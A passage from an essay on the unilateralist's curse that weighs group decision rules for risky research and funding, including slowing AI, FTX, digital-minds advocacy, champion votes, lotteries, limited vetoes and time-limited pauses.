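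For most unorthodox research, however, the harm from a mistake is much smaller than the benefit from a success. If a theoretical project fails, the funder loses a few salaries. If a success is worth ten times the loss from a failure, the field does best with three funders, and better with five than with one. The case for several independent funders is therefore strong for work that is merely unlikely to succeed. It is much weaker when a mistake could do serious damage and set back everybody else, as with a provocative public campaign or research that might speed up dangerous AI.

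Funders are not fully independent, either. Lewars admits that new foundations might hire people with the same views from the same pool. They would then make the same mistakes as existing foundations, which would reduce both the extra danger from harmful projects and the extra protection for unorthodox ones. He also suggests that funders share their assessments with each other, which reduces the curse. But if they all then follow the majority, an agenda that most of them dislike still goes unfunded. Such an agenda needs at least one funder who is willing to pay for it after hearing the others' objections.

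Lewars runs an advisory business and manages a fund, and he says readers should discount his argument accordingly. People who defend central funding often have interests too, because they work for central funders or receive money from them.

### Slowing down AI

Deliberately slowing AI development was once a fringe idea in AI safety and is now near the mainstream. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that people who worried about extinction from AI had mostly "dismissed and ignored" it. They tried not to speed AI up, and they discussed some kinds of delay under other names, but she thought they rarely asked whether anybody should try to slow it down now. Her first guess about whether it would work was "probably", but she did not claim to know, and she wanted people to think it through before rejecting it. She also warned that she was describing her own part of a large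 community.

By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Deference is only one possible reason the field hadn't taken up the idea earlier. People may instead have had good arguments against it, or the situation may have changed.

Their most common argument was that if careful developers slowed down, reckless ones would overtake them. Grace answered with a simple game in which two developers each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A developer loses 1 by building. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one has built, it takes 10 from the other. If the rival holds back, a developer gets −1 on average by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival builds, the developer gets −6 on average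 by building and −10 by holding back. Each therefore does best by copying the other, and if both hold back, neither has a reason to change.

The answer depends on the chance of disaster. With the same payoffs, each developer should build regardless of what the other does if the chance is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. A person who put the risk at 10% could therefore reject a slowdown on the merits rather than out of deference. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers. In a more detailed model, she found that going as slowly as possible could be best even with a 7% chance of doom, if one developer's safety work also made its rival's AI safer.

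Other reasons sound more like deference. Some people thought that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends at AI companies, or make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. They were giving way to objections they expected from people outside their field. Grace also mentioned discomfort with conflict and a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She said that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them about it. That suggests they had not examined their reasons very closely, although she was the one judging whether she had persuaded them.

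Her essay did not quickly win over the field's leading figures. Most of the few *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewees who took a side on a pause in 2023 and early 2024 still opposed it. But AI itself changed. Grace published three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the employees who signed the 2026 letter had worked with far more capable systems than anyone had seen when she published. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter, it was also much harder to argue that talk of slowing down would alienate AI companies. By 2026 funding had shifted too, with Tallinn's published priorities including speed limits and off-switches for AI.

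Later support for a slowdown probably came mainly from changed circumstances. That does not explain why, if Grace is right, so few people had studied the idea before 2022. If researchers had rejected it on its merits, there should have been detailed analyses of why a slowdown would fail. Grace mostly found informal objections, which is more like what we would expect if the subject were taboo. But this is one well-placed person's account, and nobody seems to have checked it against what researchers proposed and funders refused in those years.

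The letter doesn't prove that the earlier sceptics were wrong, either. Its signatories could see who else had signed, and their employers' approval made it easier to agree, so the signatures were not 1,100 independent judgments. A campaign in 2016 might also have damaged the field's credibility by warning of a danger it could not yet demonstrate. Paying two or three people to work out how a slowdown might operate would have been much less risky, and their work would have been useful in 2023 even if they had advised against trying a slowdown in 2016.

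## Is the unilateralist's curse used as an excuse for conformity?

Opponents of a second large AI safety funder cite the unilateralist's curse, but the same argument can count against almost anything new, because whoever starts a project usually has a higher opinion of it than the people who could have started it and didn't. Critics complain that people can therefore use the curse to oppose a project without showing what harm it would do.

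### Winning without showing harm

Hornbein (2020) wrote in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people on LessWrong tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. He thought plenty of obstacles already stop people from acting alone, including reflexive conformity, loyalty to friends, the risk of losing funding or promotion for dissenting, and the difficulty of working out a better way of doing anything. A general rule of conformity would add to these obstacles, although he expected independent action to do far more good than harm in most areas. He wanted people who oppose a project to argue from specific harms.

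Suppose one colleague tells the fifth researcher that her interpretability method would let a developer train a model for half the money. She can check that claim and, if it is wrong, show why. Another colleague tells her only that most of the group opposes publication, so going ahead would be unilateral. She couldn't answer this directly with findings about the method. She would first have to change her colleagues' minds, and they may not have told her what worries them.

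The second objection still has some force, because four independent judgments against publication are evidence of harm even if nobody can explain them well. But they are evidence only if each person examined the method instead of copying the others.

In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill reported that people had even treated unilateralism as a reason against competition, "as if all EA organisations should be monopolies". He gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how common this was. The argument would usually be weak, because donors can compare two organisations that do the same work and stop funding the worse one, so a mistake wastes some money and a few people's time. The people most likely to object include the first organisation's staff, who have an interest in keeping rivals out. Competition can sometimes do damage, for example if two groups give a government contradictory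 advice in a crisis, but then the objector can describe that damage.

### Whose opinions count?

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access presumably thought a leak would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would probably have kept them secret.

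They suggest that the vote might include more people. Suppose 100 officials had access and voted 95 to 5 against a leak. If 1,000 members of the public also voted, 600 of them in favour, the leak would win with 55% of the vote. Whether the same leak goes against the majority therefore depends on who is counted.

There are good arguments for giving a vote to more people than those able to act. Bostrom and colleagues describe a project supported by two of the three people who could carry it out but opposed by nearly all of the millions it would affect. They also consider giving a vote to anyone competent to judge. But they don't settle which group should vote, so two people can both follow the principle of conformity and reach opposite conclusions. An objector and a person who wants to act can each choose the group that agrees with them.

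Sometimes outsiders cannot vote because they lack the relevant information. In an example from the 2013 working paper, a few scientists know how to make HIV spread through the air. They can't ask the public whether to publish this without telling the public how to do it. The paper suggests imagining how people would vote if they knew. Ellsberg could have done the same for the American public, but he would have been relying on his own guess about their votes. People who think they are right tend to expect that others would agree if they knew the facts.

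Counting people is also misleading when many of them repeat one authority. A commenter on Hornbein's post imagined a population in which 90% get their opinion on some question from the same guru. The other 10% follow many different gurus, who all think the first one is wrong. If we simply count people, anyone who acts against the first guru's advice is a unilateralist.

Among 100 researchers who each judge correctly 75% of the time, 90 might repeat one person's judgment while the other ten judge independently. If all ten disagree with the 90, there are ten independent judgments against one, and the odds that the minority is right are 3^9 to 1, or about 20,000 to 1. The ten may also share a source. But anyone who appeals to the majority should be able to say roughly how many of its members looked at the evidence.

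The same commenter also argued that, to get independent judgments, a group needs members who seriously consider that the group may be wrong. People worried about the curse may discourage such doubt, because someone who has talked herself into an unpopular view might act on it. If the group succeeds in discouraging doubt, its later majorities will be larger and less informative.

### What the 2013 and 2016 versions concede

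Bostrom and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms. In both versions of their paper, they accept that their principle might not have done good on balance if everyone had followed it in the past. They are more candid in the 2013 version, where they call it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that the principle seems to count against Galileo. In a footnote, they offer the partial defence that Galileo may not have faced a true case of the curse, since it is unclear that many other people could have done what he did, or that everyone involved cared only about the common good.

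Hornbein noticed that Galileo had disappeared from the 2016 article. The main text no longer mentions him, and a phrase about "Galileo's time" has become one about the period before the Enlightenment. There are several other differences:

| Point | 2013 working paper | 2016 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History may count against the principle | Included | Included |
| Galileo | Included | Not in the main text |
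| People may remember successes better than failures | Included | Included |
| Past mavericks may have been lucky | Included | Cut |
| Lifting the curse could make things worse if people already conform too much | Discussed at length | Brief mention in the conclusion |
| The principle could help groups that are already powerful | Included, with Ellsberg as an example | Cut, with Ellsberg moved to the discussion of history |

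Hornbein also wrote that the 2016 version had lost most of its discussion of how unilateralism helped science. This slightly overstates the cuts, since the article still credits mavericks with much of what people now regard as progress and ends with a passage on independence in science. Because that central concession survived, and academic articles often lose material before publication, the cuts are weak evidence that anyone wanted to hide it.

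In one of the cut passages, the 2013 paper explains that what people should do now depends on why past mavericks did good. If they were merely lucky, people should adopt the principle today, because nobody can count on more luck. If they did good because everyone else was too deferential, the case for adopting it depends on whether people are still too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues compared lifting only the curse to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

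The five researchers can illustrate this. Suppose they are so afraid of blame that each supports a project only if her estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. The last column gives the average result of 100 proposals, half worth +1 and half worth −1:

| How the group decides | Good projects that go ahead | Harmful projects that go ahead | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fear, anyone may act | over 99% | 58% | +21 |
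| Fear, anyone may act | 97% | 11% | +43 |
| Fear, majority vote | 50% | 0.01% | +25 |
| No fear, majority vote | 97% | 3% | +47 |

The fearful group does quite well when anyone may act, because its members' timidity happens to offset the curse. If it switches to a majority vote, it loses nearly half of its good projects, and the result falls from +43 to +25. A majority vote is the best rule only if the members also stop being afraid. So Hornbein's complaint can be right even though the mathematics of the curse is correct.

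### How strong is the historical case?

Hornbein gives four more examples of people who did good by acting alone. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Ignaz Semmelweis pressed his fellow doctors to wash their hands. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom.

Most of these cases have little bearing on the curse. Schindler and Tubman were resisting people who wanted something monstrous, not correcting the mistakes of colleagues who shared their aims. One commenter made a similar point about Ellsberg, that many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Petrov is an awkward example because he helped to prevent an action rather than starting one. Semmelweis fits best, since the doctors who rejected his advice presumably also wanted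 their patients to live.

A list of heroes also leaves out the failures, which Bostrom and colleagues suggest may have been more common than the successes but less extreme. The rare successes could still outweigh the failures. If one project in twenty gains 100 and the other nineteen lose 2 each, the twenty together gain 62. Settling this would take a sample of unilateral acts chosen without knowing how they turned out, and nobody seems to have collected one.

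Even a good record might not continue. Another commenter on Hornbein's post argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would soon have invented it, whereas a future invention might end human history. Someone else replied that every age could call its inventions uniquely dangerous, and that people have always feared new things. That is a reason to distrust the feeling that this time is different, but how easily a modified virus spreads doesn't depend on whether people were right to fear earlier inventions.

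The size of the possible harm also changes the result for the fearful researchers. If each harmful project does ten times as much damage but is no easier to recognise, the group now loses an average of 6 over 100 proposals when anyone may act, but still gains 25 with a majority vote. Too much caution is therefore a much better reason to reject the principle for ordinary research than for research that could cause a catastrophe.

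Hornbein made an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but thought that people there already understood the danger and that well-meaning individuals played at most a minor part. There are counterexamples to both claims. In 1979 the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism. They thought that weakening nuclear secrecy justified helping other countries to get the bomb. People also do not always understand the danger early. Most of the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria had at first doubted that the bacteria were very dangerous.

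The principle of conformity applies to objectors too. A commenter on Hornbein's post pointed to an earlier LessWrong post titled "The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse". If three of the five researchers want to publish and one objector cites the curse against them, she is misapplying it, because under the principle she should defer to the majority.

This answers the objection to the principle itself, but not the objection to how people use it. Bostrom and colleagues say they sometimes mention only the case of undertaking a project, to keep the explanation simple, and the name "unilateralist's curse" suggests the same case. Someone who picked up the idea in conversation may never have heard that the principle also restrains the person who says no.

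### MacAskill's essay and the collapse of FTX

MacAskill's essay, published in spring 2022, described effective altruists as generally too cautious. Much of the money he was discussing came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fortune MacAskill put at $24 billion. He called it "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was vegan and drove a Corolla. FTX collapsed about six months later, and it emerged that the company had misused its customers' money.

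In the essay, MacAskill warned that funding could fall a lot "if FTX crashes", and he worried that people deferred too much to those they considered especially clever. But he thought the movement was managing the risk of doing harm "pretty well". A reader replied that the greatest danger of so much new money was that it would reward deception and attract people willing to deceive.

After the collapse, some critics drew a lesson opposite to MacAskill's. Matthews (2022), in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, blamed philosophical errors and wanted the movement to copy older charitable institutions' practices and take far fewer risks. According to a forum reader's account of *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer did not think utilitarianism or concern for the long-term future was the main cause.

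In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that over a million people had lost money and that he had been too trusting. Axios (2024) reported that he had resolved to encourage conventional corporate governance wherever he was involved, and to stop thinking of fellow effective altruists as morally exceptional.

FTX's collapse is strong evidence that the movement had been careless about one very rich donor, but weaker evidence about the unilateralist's curse. Bankman-Fried committed fraud, rather than making an honest mistake about the common good that a vote among well-meaning colleagues would have corrected. If effective altruists had voted in early 2022 on whether to take his money, they would very probably have said yes. MacAskill mentions that in March 2022, the pooled forecast of users on the site Metaculus was a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that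 year.

Deferring to the majority would therefore not have helped, and it may have been part of the problem. Commenters on MacAskill's post discussed a report in *Time* that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leaders of the movement about him years earlier. MacAskill thought many people had wrongly assumed that those early doubts were mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He thought that pooling people's opinions better might have helped a bit, but that it would have helped much more to know that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer.

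People still disagree about how much insiders could have known. In the comments on *A personal statement on FTX*, one reader thought it unfair to expect the movement to spot what professional investors had missed. Another replied that MacAskill and other advisers to FTX's charitable fund knew more about Bankman-Fried's character and his relationships with colleagues.

Ryan Carey, commenting on MacAskill's 2024 post, argued that effective altruism had contributed to the fraud through its people, money, reputation and ideas. He listed unilateralism as an element of an earlier scandal, but not among these four contributions. A movement can be too timid about starting a rival charity and too trusting of a billionaire at the same time. The remedy for too much trust is to check accounts and investigate warnings, which doesn't require giving every colleague a say over every project.

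### When is an appeal to the curse sound?

Someone who cites the curse against a project should be able to answer yes to five questions:

- Do the people involved want the same outcome? If not, those who object may be protecting their own interests.
- Did they form their estimates independently? If most of them copied one person, a large majority may be worth little more than one opinion.
- Could one person or organisation bring about the result alone? If others would have to join in, their refusal is already a check.
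- Could a mistake do serious harm that is difficult to undo? If not, it may be better to try the project and see.
- Is the field free of excessive caution? If people there already hold back too much, another reason to hold back could make things worse.

The fifth question is the hardest to answer. In experiments on information cascades, participants trusted their own evidence too much, whereas grant reviewers readily moved their scores towards other people's. People may also be bold in one part of a field and timid in another. An objector who can't answer the question should at least avoid assuming that the most cautious choice is the safe one.

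If the answer to any of the questions is no, the project may still be a bad idea, but the objector has to rely more on a specific account of the harm, as Hornbein wanted.

### The case of advocacy for digital minds

A recent essay, *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, applies the curse to campaigns on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration for their own sake. In its main example, ten advocacy organisations are each right 90% of the time in difficult cases. AI companies announce a new design that is more likely to have morally important experiences. Nine organisations correctly decide that it is too early to make the subject a national political issue. The tenth disagrees and launches a campaign.

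If ten organisations each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful campaign, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or 35%. The essay suggests that organisations should ask internal and external critics to look for flaws in their plans. If this cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, the chance that none launched the campaign would rise to 74%. A simpler rule, that an organisation can act only if at least one other agrees, would also give 74% with the error rate still at 10%. A majority vote would give about 99.99%.

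But the example assumes that campaigning now is a mistake. If campaigning now were right and all ten had to agree, at least one would object 65% of the time. The essay does point out that unilateral action and required consensus are opposite ends of a spectrum, and that acting alone can be beneficial when the possible harm is small and reversible. But its remedies mostly concern the organisation that wants to act.

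Advocates for digital minds probably share some broad aims, such as preventing suffering on a huge scale, but they may disagree about priorities. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* gives the example of rigorous tests of AI welfare, which look useful to people focused on the near term but less clearly so to people focused on the more distant future. Aims diverge further outside the group. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* warns that some people working on other problems with AI may oppose this advocacy because they fear it will draw attention away from their own work. An advocate should listen to their arguments, but should not count their objections as neutral estimates of what is good for digital minds.

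It is harder to know how independent the estimates are. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert thought it 90% likely that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. Agreement on that question doesn't settle when to start a political campaign, and people who answer a survey separately may still have learned from the same few writers. In a young field, nine organisations that advise patience might have only two or three independent reasons for it.

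Whether one organisation could cause the harm alone depends on what it does. The essay lists four possible mistakes: starting an AI rights movement, making digital minds a lasting political topic, persuading governments to pass laws, and picking fights with people who are indifferent or hostile. An organisation can pick a fight by itself, but it has to convince legislators to get a law passed, and a movement needs people who want to join. The essay accounts for this with a second example, in which any two advocates can start a movement together. Still, the more people who have to agree, the less the outcome depends on the most optimistic organisation.

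Campaigning early and waiting could both do real harm. A clumsy early campaign could provoke a backlash that makes later efforts harder. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* describes a different danger, in which the public wrongly decides that early AI systems are conscious and society commits to a future populated mostly by machines that feel nothing. But even the essay on advocacy accepts that waiting could mean good policies arrive too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Nobody can undo suffering that has already happened, so delay isn't reversible here in the way it often is with a draft paper.

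The essay is weakest on whether advocates are already too cautious. It cites evidence that people in many professions reason in ways that lead to the curse, but its examples of harmful campaigns for digital minds are hypothetical. It still advises advocates to act later than they think best when the danger is acting too early. It also suggests that anyone with a new idea should ask why nobody has tried it, since others may have rejected it as harmful. That question is sensible, but the others may also have been waiting for someone else to go first. If every organisation treats the others' inaction as a warning, they could all wait for years even though none of them has found a good reason to.

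The advice to consult has better support, partly because consulting reveals people's reasons. In the essay's example, the organisation that wants to campaign learns why its peers expect harm. It can then check whether those reasons are good and independent, and whether they still apply when circumstances change. None of this requires knowing whether the field as a whole is too cautious or too bold.

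## How can a field hear objections without letting one objector decide?

A group that has consulted widely still has to decide, and it can err by blocking a good project or by allowing a harmful one. Most rules make one of these errors less likely and the other more likely, but a few reduce both by giving the group better information.

### Finding the median when only objectors reply

MacAskill's advice to follow the majority view is easy to apply when everybody gives a view, but a researcher will often just email her draft to twenty colleagues and see who answers. Suppose publication is worth +1, so about 17 of the twenty would approve and 3 would object. If one supporter in ten replies and four objectors in five reply, she can expect about two messages in favour and two or three against. About 60% of the replies will oppose a project that 84% of her colleagues support.

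She can correct for this if she knows how many people read the draft. If publication had been worth −1, the same habits would have produced 13 or 14 objections. Three objections are therefore a fairly good sign if twenty people read the draft, but would be a bad one if only four did.

A simpler method is to ask a fixed list of people for a yes or no by a set date, and count only the answers of those who have read the draft. The group should settle the list before anyone knows who will object. Otherwise, both the researcher and the objector can add allies.

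The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three colleagues think a project is slightly useful and two think it could cause a catastrophe, the median view is to go ahead. So the group should also ask how bad the harm could be and, if anyone gives an alarming answer, consider how likely that harm is as well as how severe.

### Writing judgments down first

If five people with the same errors as before go along with whoever speaks first, they will block 16% of projects worth +1 and allow 16% of projects worth −1. If they instead take a few minutes to write down their judgments privately before the discussion, then follow the majority, both figures fall to 3%.

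Someone outside the project should collect the answers and show them to everybody at once, without names. In a group of five, people may still recognise each other's opinions, so this only partly protects a junior researcher who disagrees with her supervisor. Asking each person for their reasons and how confident they are also helps, because a bare count gives a guess the same weight as a careful analysis.

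A poll cannot make judgments independent if everyone has already heard what the most respected colleague thinks. It also does not correct a bias that the whole group shares.

### Asking what would remove the objection

A group can ask anyone who objects to name the harm, explain how the project would cause it, and say what evidence or change would remove the objection, so that the researcher has something to test or cut. A colleague who fears that an interpretability method will make training cheaper might agree to withdraw her objection if a trial shows no saving, or if the draft leaves out one section.

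In the earlier example of five people with a veto, each objected to 75% of harmful projects and 25% of good ones, so 24% of good projects went ahead and almost no harmful ones did. If the new requirement lowers those rates to 60% for harmful projects and 10% for good ones, 59% of good projects go ahead and 1% of harmful ones do.

The result is worse if people find their well-founded worries hard to put into words. If each person objects to only 30% of harmful projects, 17% of harmful projects go ahead. A group should therefore still count a vague objection as one vote, even if it no longer lets that objection stop the project. Someone with evidence too dangerous to share openly still needs a trusted person to examine it.

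### The Villum Experiment

A champion rule makes one strong supporter enough to fund a project. The Villum Foundation in Denmark uses one in the Villum Experiment, a grant programme for unusual ideas in the technical and natural sciences that made its first awards in 2017. The foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025) explains that review panels typically decide by consensus, which may exclude breakthrough ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance".

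Under the terms for reviewers in Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* (2024), applicants are anonymous. Three reviewers from outside Denmark score each proposal for originality, potential impact and fit with the programme. They must not meet or coordinate their answers. The foundation looks for reviewers with broad knowledge of several disciplines. This may help unusual proposals, since the specialists in Boudreau's experiment gave harsher scores.

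Each reviewer also has one decisive vote to use on a proposal she finds extraordinary. The foundation ranks all the proposals by their reviews and breaks ties using the reviewers' stated confidence. It then "strives to grant" every proposal that received a decisive vote, along with those with the best reviews overall.

The 2025 panel had 21 members, according to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), so it could cast at most 21 decisive votes. The foundation still screens applicants' CVs and disqualifies those who fail. It has also said that its board must make strong arguments to reject an idea that a reviewer has flagged, so a critic can't block such a proposal with a low score.

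Nobody seems to have published a test of the programme's decisive vote. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 of the programme's grant recipients, who had found mainstream funding conservative and controlling. They had reason to prefer the programme that chose them, and the interviews cannot show which projects would have been rejected without a decisive vote.

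*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) studied who receives the money and describes funding as depending solely on ranked, combined scores. This does not match the foundation's own account. Both descriptions could be roughly right if decisive votes rarely changed who won, but then the rule allowing those votes would have had little effect.

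The timing of reviewers' votes may matter a good deal. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani compares votes cast before reviewers know each other's opinions with votes cast during or after a panel discussion. A reviewer who votes early, as at Villum, may waste her vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. A reviewer who votes later can avoid that, but she may be afraid to support a proposal once she learns that everyone else dislikes it. A funder could try to avoid both problems by showing reviewers the provisional ranking and letting them vote in private.

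Feliciani expects evaluating such rules to take many years, because few projects will depend on them. Suppose a rule funds ten extra projects a year, and 15% of them lead to an important discovery, compared with 5% of ordinary projects. The funder would need about 140 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference, and funding that many under the rule would take 14 years.

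### Golden tickets at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has been considering a similar rule for some time. Science|Business reported an early plan to give reviewers a "Golden Ticket" for proposals they thought had great potential, even if the rest of the panel disagreed. NSF hoped to avoid "regression to the mean", in which panels reward the least divisive proposals. As of October 2025, Feliciani knew of no public report on the plan's progress.

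Brian Stone, who was then performing the duties of NSF's director, told scientists that the agency would experiment with golden tickets for proposals that "may not survive panel consensus" (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). He added that every funded proposal would still have to meet a standard of scientific rigour, so a ticket could fund a proposal the panel disliked but not one it found unsound.

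NSF also has a new Office of Metascience, which will assess the agency's new initiatives, expand the successful ones and retire the rest, but there are no results yet. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, thinks nobody can currently judge most proposed reforms of the agency, because there has been too little experimentation and there is no widely accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. A golden ticket could therefore change which projects win without anyone being able to tell whether the new winners were better.

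### Separate judges at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its main process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. Recommenders can discuss the applications and revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree on a score. Software then lets them take turns assigning small amounts of money, each time to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point.

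In a simple version, six recommenders share $60 million equally. If one thinks a $500,000 project is the best use of money and the other five think it worthless, she can fund all of it from her $10 million. The other five can withhold their own money, but they can't cancel her contribution. If projects were ranked by average score, this one would probably come near the bottom.

But any later stage can bring the veto back, as the outside panel on disputed grants may have done in 2026. There seems to be no public comparison of the projects that one recommender championed with those that most recommenders liked, so it is hard to say whether SFF's champions have chosen well.

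### Regranting and lotteries

In regranting, a funder gives several people a budget each to grant on their own judgment. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill wrote that the Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund, set up such a programme largely to spread out its decisions. Someone with an unusual idea could take it to several people with different perspectives and networks. Regranting affects the two errors much as having more funders does, though small budgets limit the damage from each mistake. The money may still come from one source, as it did here, and FTX's collapse cut it off for everyone at once.

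A partial lottery reduces the power of both critics and champions. Reviewers first remove the proposals that fall below a standard, and the funder then draws lots among the rest. If forty proposals pass and there is money for ten, each has a 25% chance, whether every reviewer liked it or one thought it was foolish. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has chosen some projects this way. In the foundation's interim report, *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*, the researcher Dagmar Simon argued that conservative criteria in ordinary peer review tend to promote mainstream research.

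Another trial at the same foundation suggests that funders may lose little by leaving some choices to chance. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* compared an ordinary panel with a system in which applicants review each other's proposals. Of 140 proposals submitted in 2024, the panel chose 11 and the applicants chose 10, but they agreed on only three. Two random selections of those sizes would have had about one in common. The panel and the applicants may have valued different things, but such weak agreement makes it doubtful that either could rank the best proposals precisely.

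A draw takes no account of danger, however. Reviewers have to remove any proposal that might do serious harm before the lottery begins.

### Does a champion rule favour the most optimistic person?

Letting any one supporter decide can get harmful proposals funded, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose three reviewers read each proposal. The proposals' true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewers' errors have the same standard deviation. If any reviewer could fund every proposal she thought good, 35% of the funded proposals would be harmful.

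A reviewer with a single vote has to be much more selective. Under these assumptions, the chance that a proposal is harmful equals the share of all possible proposals that she would rate more highly. If she reads *n* proposals and picks her favourite, that share averages

1/(*n* + 1).

With 40 proposals, her favourite has a 2.4% chance of being harmful. The odds are 40 to 1 that it is good, so it is worth funding unless the harm would be more than 40 times the benefit.

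This depends on her making only ordinary errors. If she badly misreads one proposal, she may rank it first for that reason and give it her vote. The other reviewers may see the problem, but under a champion rule their low scores don't stop the grant.

Villum can tolerate such mistakes because its grants are small. Applicants can receive up to 2 million Danish kroner (roughly $300,000) for up to two years, according to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*. If an idea fails, the foundation usually loses the money and the researchers move on.

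But limiting the money doesn't always limit the harm. Someone might modify a virus for less than a small grant, and posting a draft online is free. A champion rule suits projects that people can stop and that would at worst waste time and money. Any other project should first have to pass a safety check that a champion can't overrule.

### Vetoes with limits

Limiting the number of vetoes can also make them more accurate. In 2017 effective altruists were discussing EA Funds, a new set of funds that made grants on behalf of many donors. One suggestion was to appoint several managers with different worldviews to each fund and give each manager three vetoes a year.

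In the example with 40 proposals, if a manager vetoes everything she thinks is harmful, 25% of her vetoes will stop a good project. If she has only three vetoes, she will use them on the three proposals she rates lowest, and only about 5% of those will be good. But about 20 of the 40 proposals are harmful, and three managers with three vetoes each can stop at most nine, so limited vetoes have to supplement an ordinary vote.

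The right number of vetoes is hard to choose in advance. A manager who has used all three by October can't stop a dangerous proposal in November, while one with two left in December may use them on projects she merely dislikes. Another participant in the 2017 discussion warned that vetoes have their own unilateralist's curse, perhaps a worse one.

A veto can also be limited to one kind of use. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting institutions stop AI research from reaching the military or abusive surveillance systems when the risk of harm is credible. The veto would apply to transfer and deployment, so researchers could still investigate and publish. In the paper's sample charter, a university committee has eight members, including two from the community, and needs five votes to block a use. It has 30 days to deliberate and must publish its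 decision. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews every veto each year.

Although they call this a veto, it is much closer to a majority vote. If the committee's members make the same errors as the five researchers, the difference is large:

| Rule | Good projects (worth +1) stopped | Harmful projects (worth −1) allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of five people may block | 58% | 0.01% |
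| Any of eight people may block | 75% | almost 0% |
| Five of eight people must vote to block | 0.4% | 3% |

However, these figures leave out conflicts of interest, and Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities on the committee partly because researchers may overlook those communities' interests.

They expect review to delay research by 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest for work that takes years. They give no data for this estimate, and an appeal could take longer. Researchers who already find three months too long to wait for a conference's decision may not consider the added delay modest.

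The veto may be hard to keep within its limits. Sahoo and colleagues say it should not cover publication, but one of their sample grant conditions requires a committee to review research on autonomous systems before it is published. They also suggest that reviewers could have vetted individual papers on facial recognition before they were published. A committee set up to examine weapons contracts could end up deciding which papers get published.

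For the interpretability method, a narrow veto might cover the release of code that makes training cheaper, but not the findings about hidden behaviour in models. This works only if the researchers can separate the two. If readers can work out how to write the code from the findings, withholding the code will achieve little.

### Halts that end

A group can also let one person delay a project but not stop it. Suppose any of the five researchers can impose a month's pause, after which a majority decides. Somebody will pause 58% of projects worth +1, but the majority will reject only 3%. If a month's delay reduces a project's benefit by 2%, the pauses lower the average benefit by just over 1%. The group still allows only 3% of projects worth −1, and it has a month to look for evidence.

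A pause needs a stated condition for ending, such as a test result, and someone other than the objector to judge whether the group has met it. Otherwise the objector can keep finding new reasons to wait. For most projects it also makes sense to set a date on which the pause ends unless a majority extends it. But if the possible harm is catastrophic, work should resume only when the group has met the condition.

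*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that the company had halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well its models can hack, and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic later lifted part of the halt. A partial restart lets safer work continue while riskier work waits.

But Anthropic imposed the halt on itself, so it could choose what to stop and when to resume. The example does not show how a developer would respond to an outside objector whose judgment it rejected.

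### Two procedures for the five researchers

The five researchers have to decide whether to publish the draft about their interpretability method and whether to test the method on their own models. They can't take the draft back once it's published, but they can stop testing at any time, so they could use a different procedure for each decision.

Five researchers deciding whether to publish a method could combine a private poll with a short pause and a majority vote. Suppose they write down their estimates before they meet, and these are +2.1, +1.4, +0.9, +0.6 and −0.3. The objector, who wrote −0.3, can then see that her four colleagues reached positive estimates independently. She explains that the method might make training much cheaper and asks for a month's pause. She will withdraw her objection if a trial on a small model shows a saving of less than 5%.

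If the trial shows a saving of 2%, they publish a month late. If it shows 40%, she has found something the other four missed, and some of them will probably change their minds. If the result is unclear, they vote on what they know, and the majority publishes.

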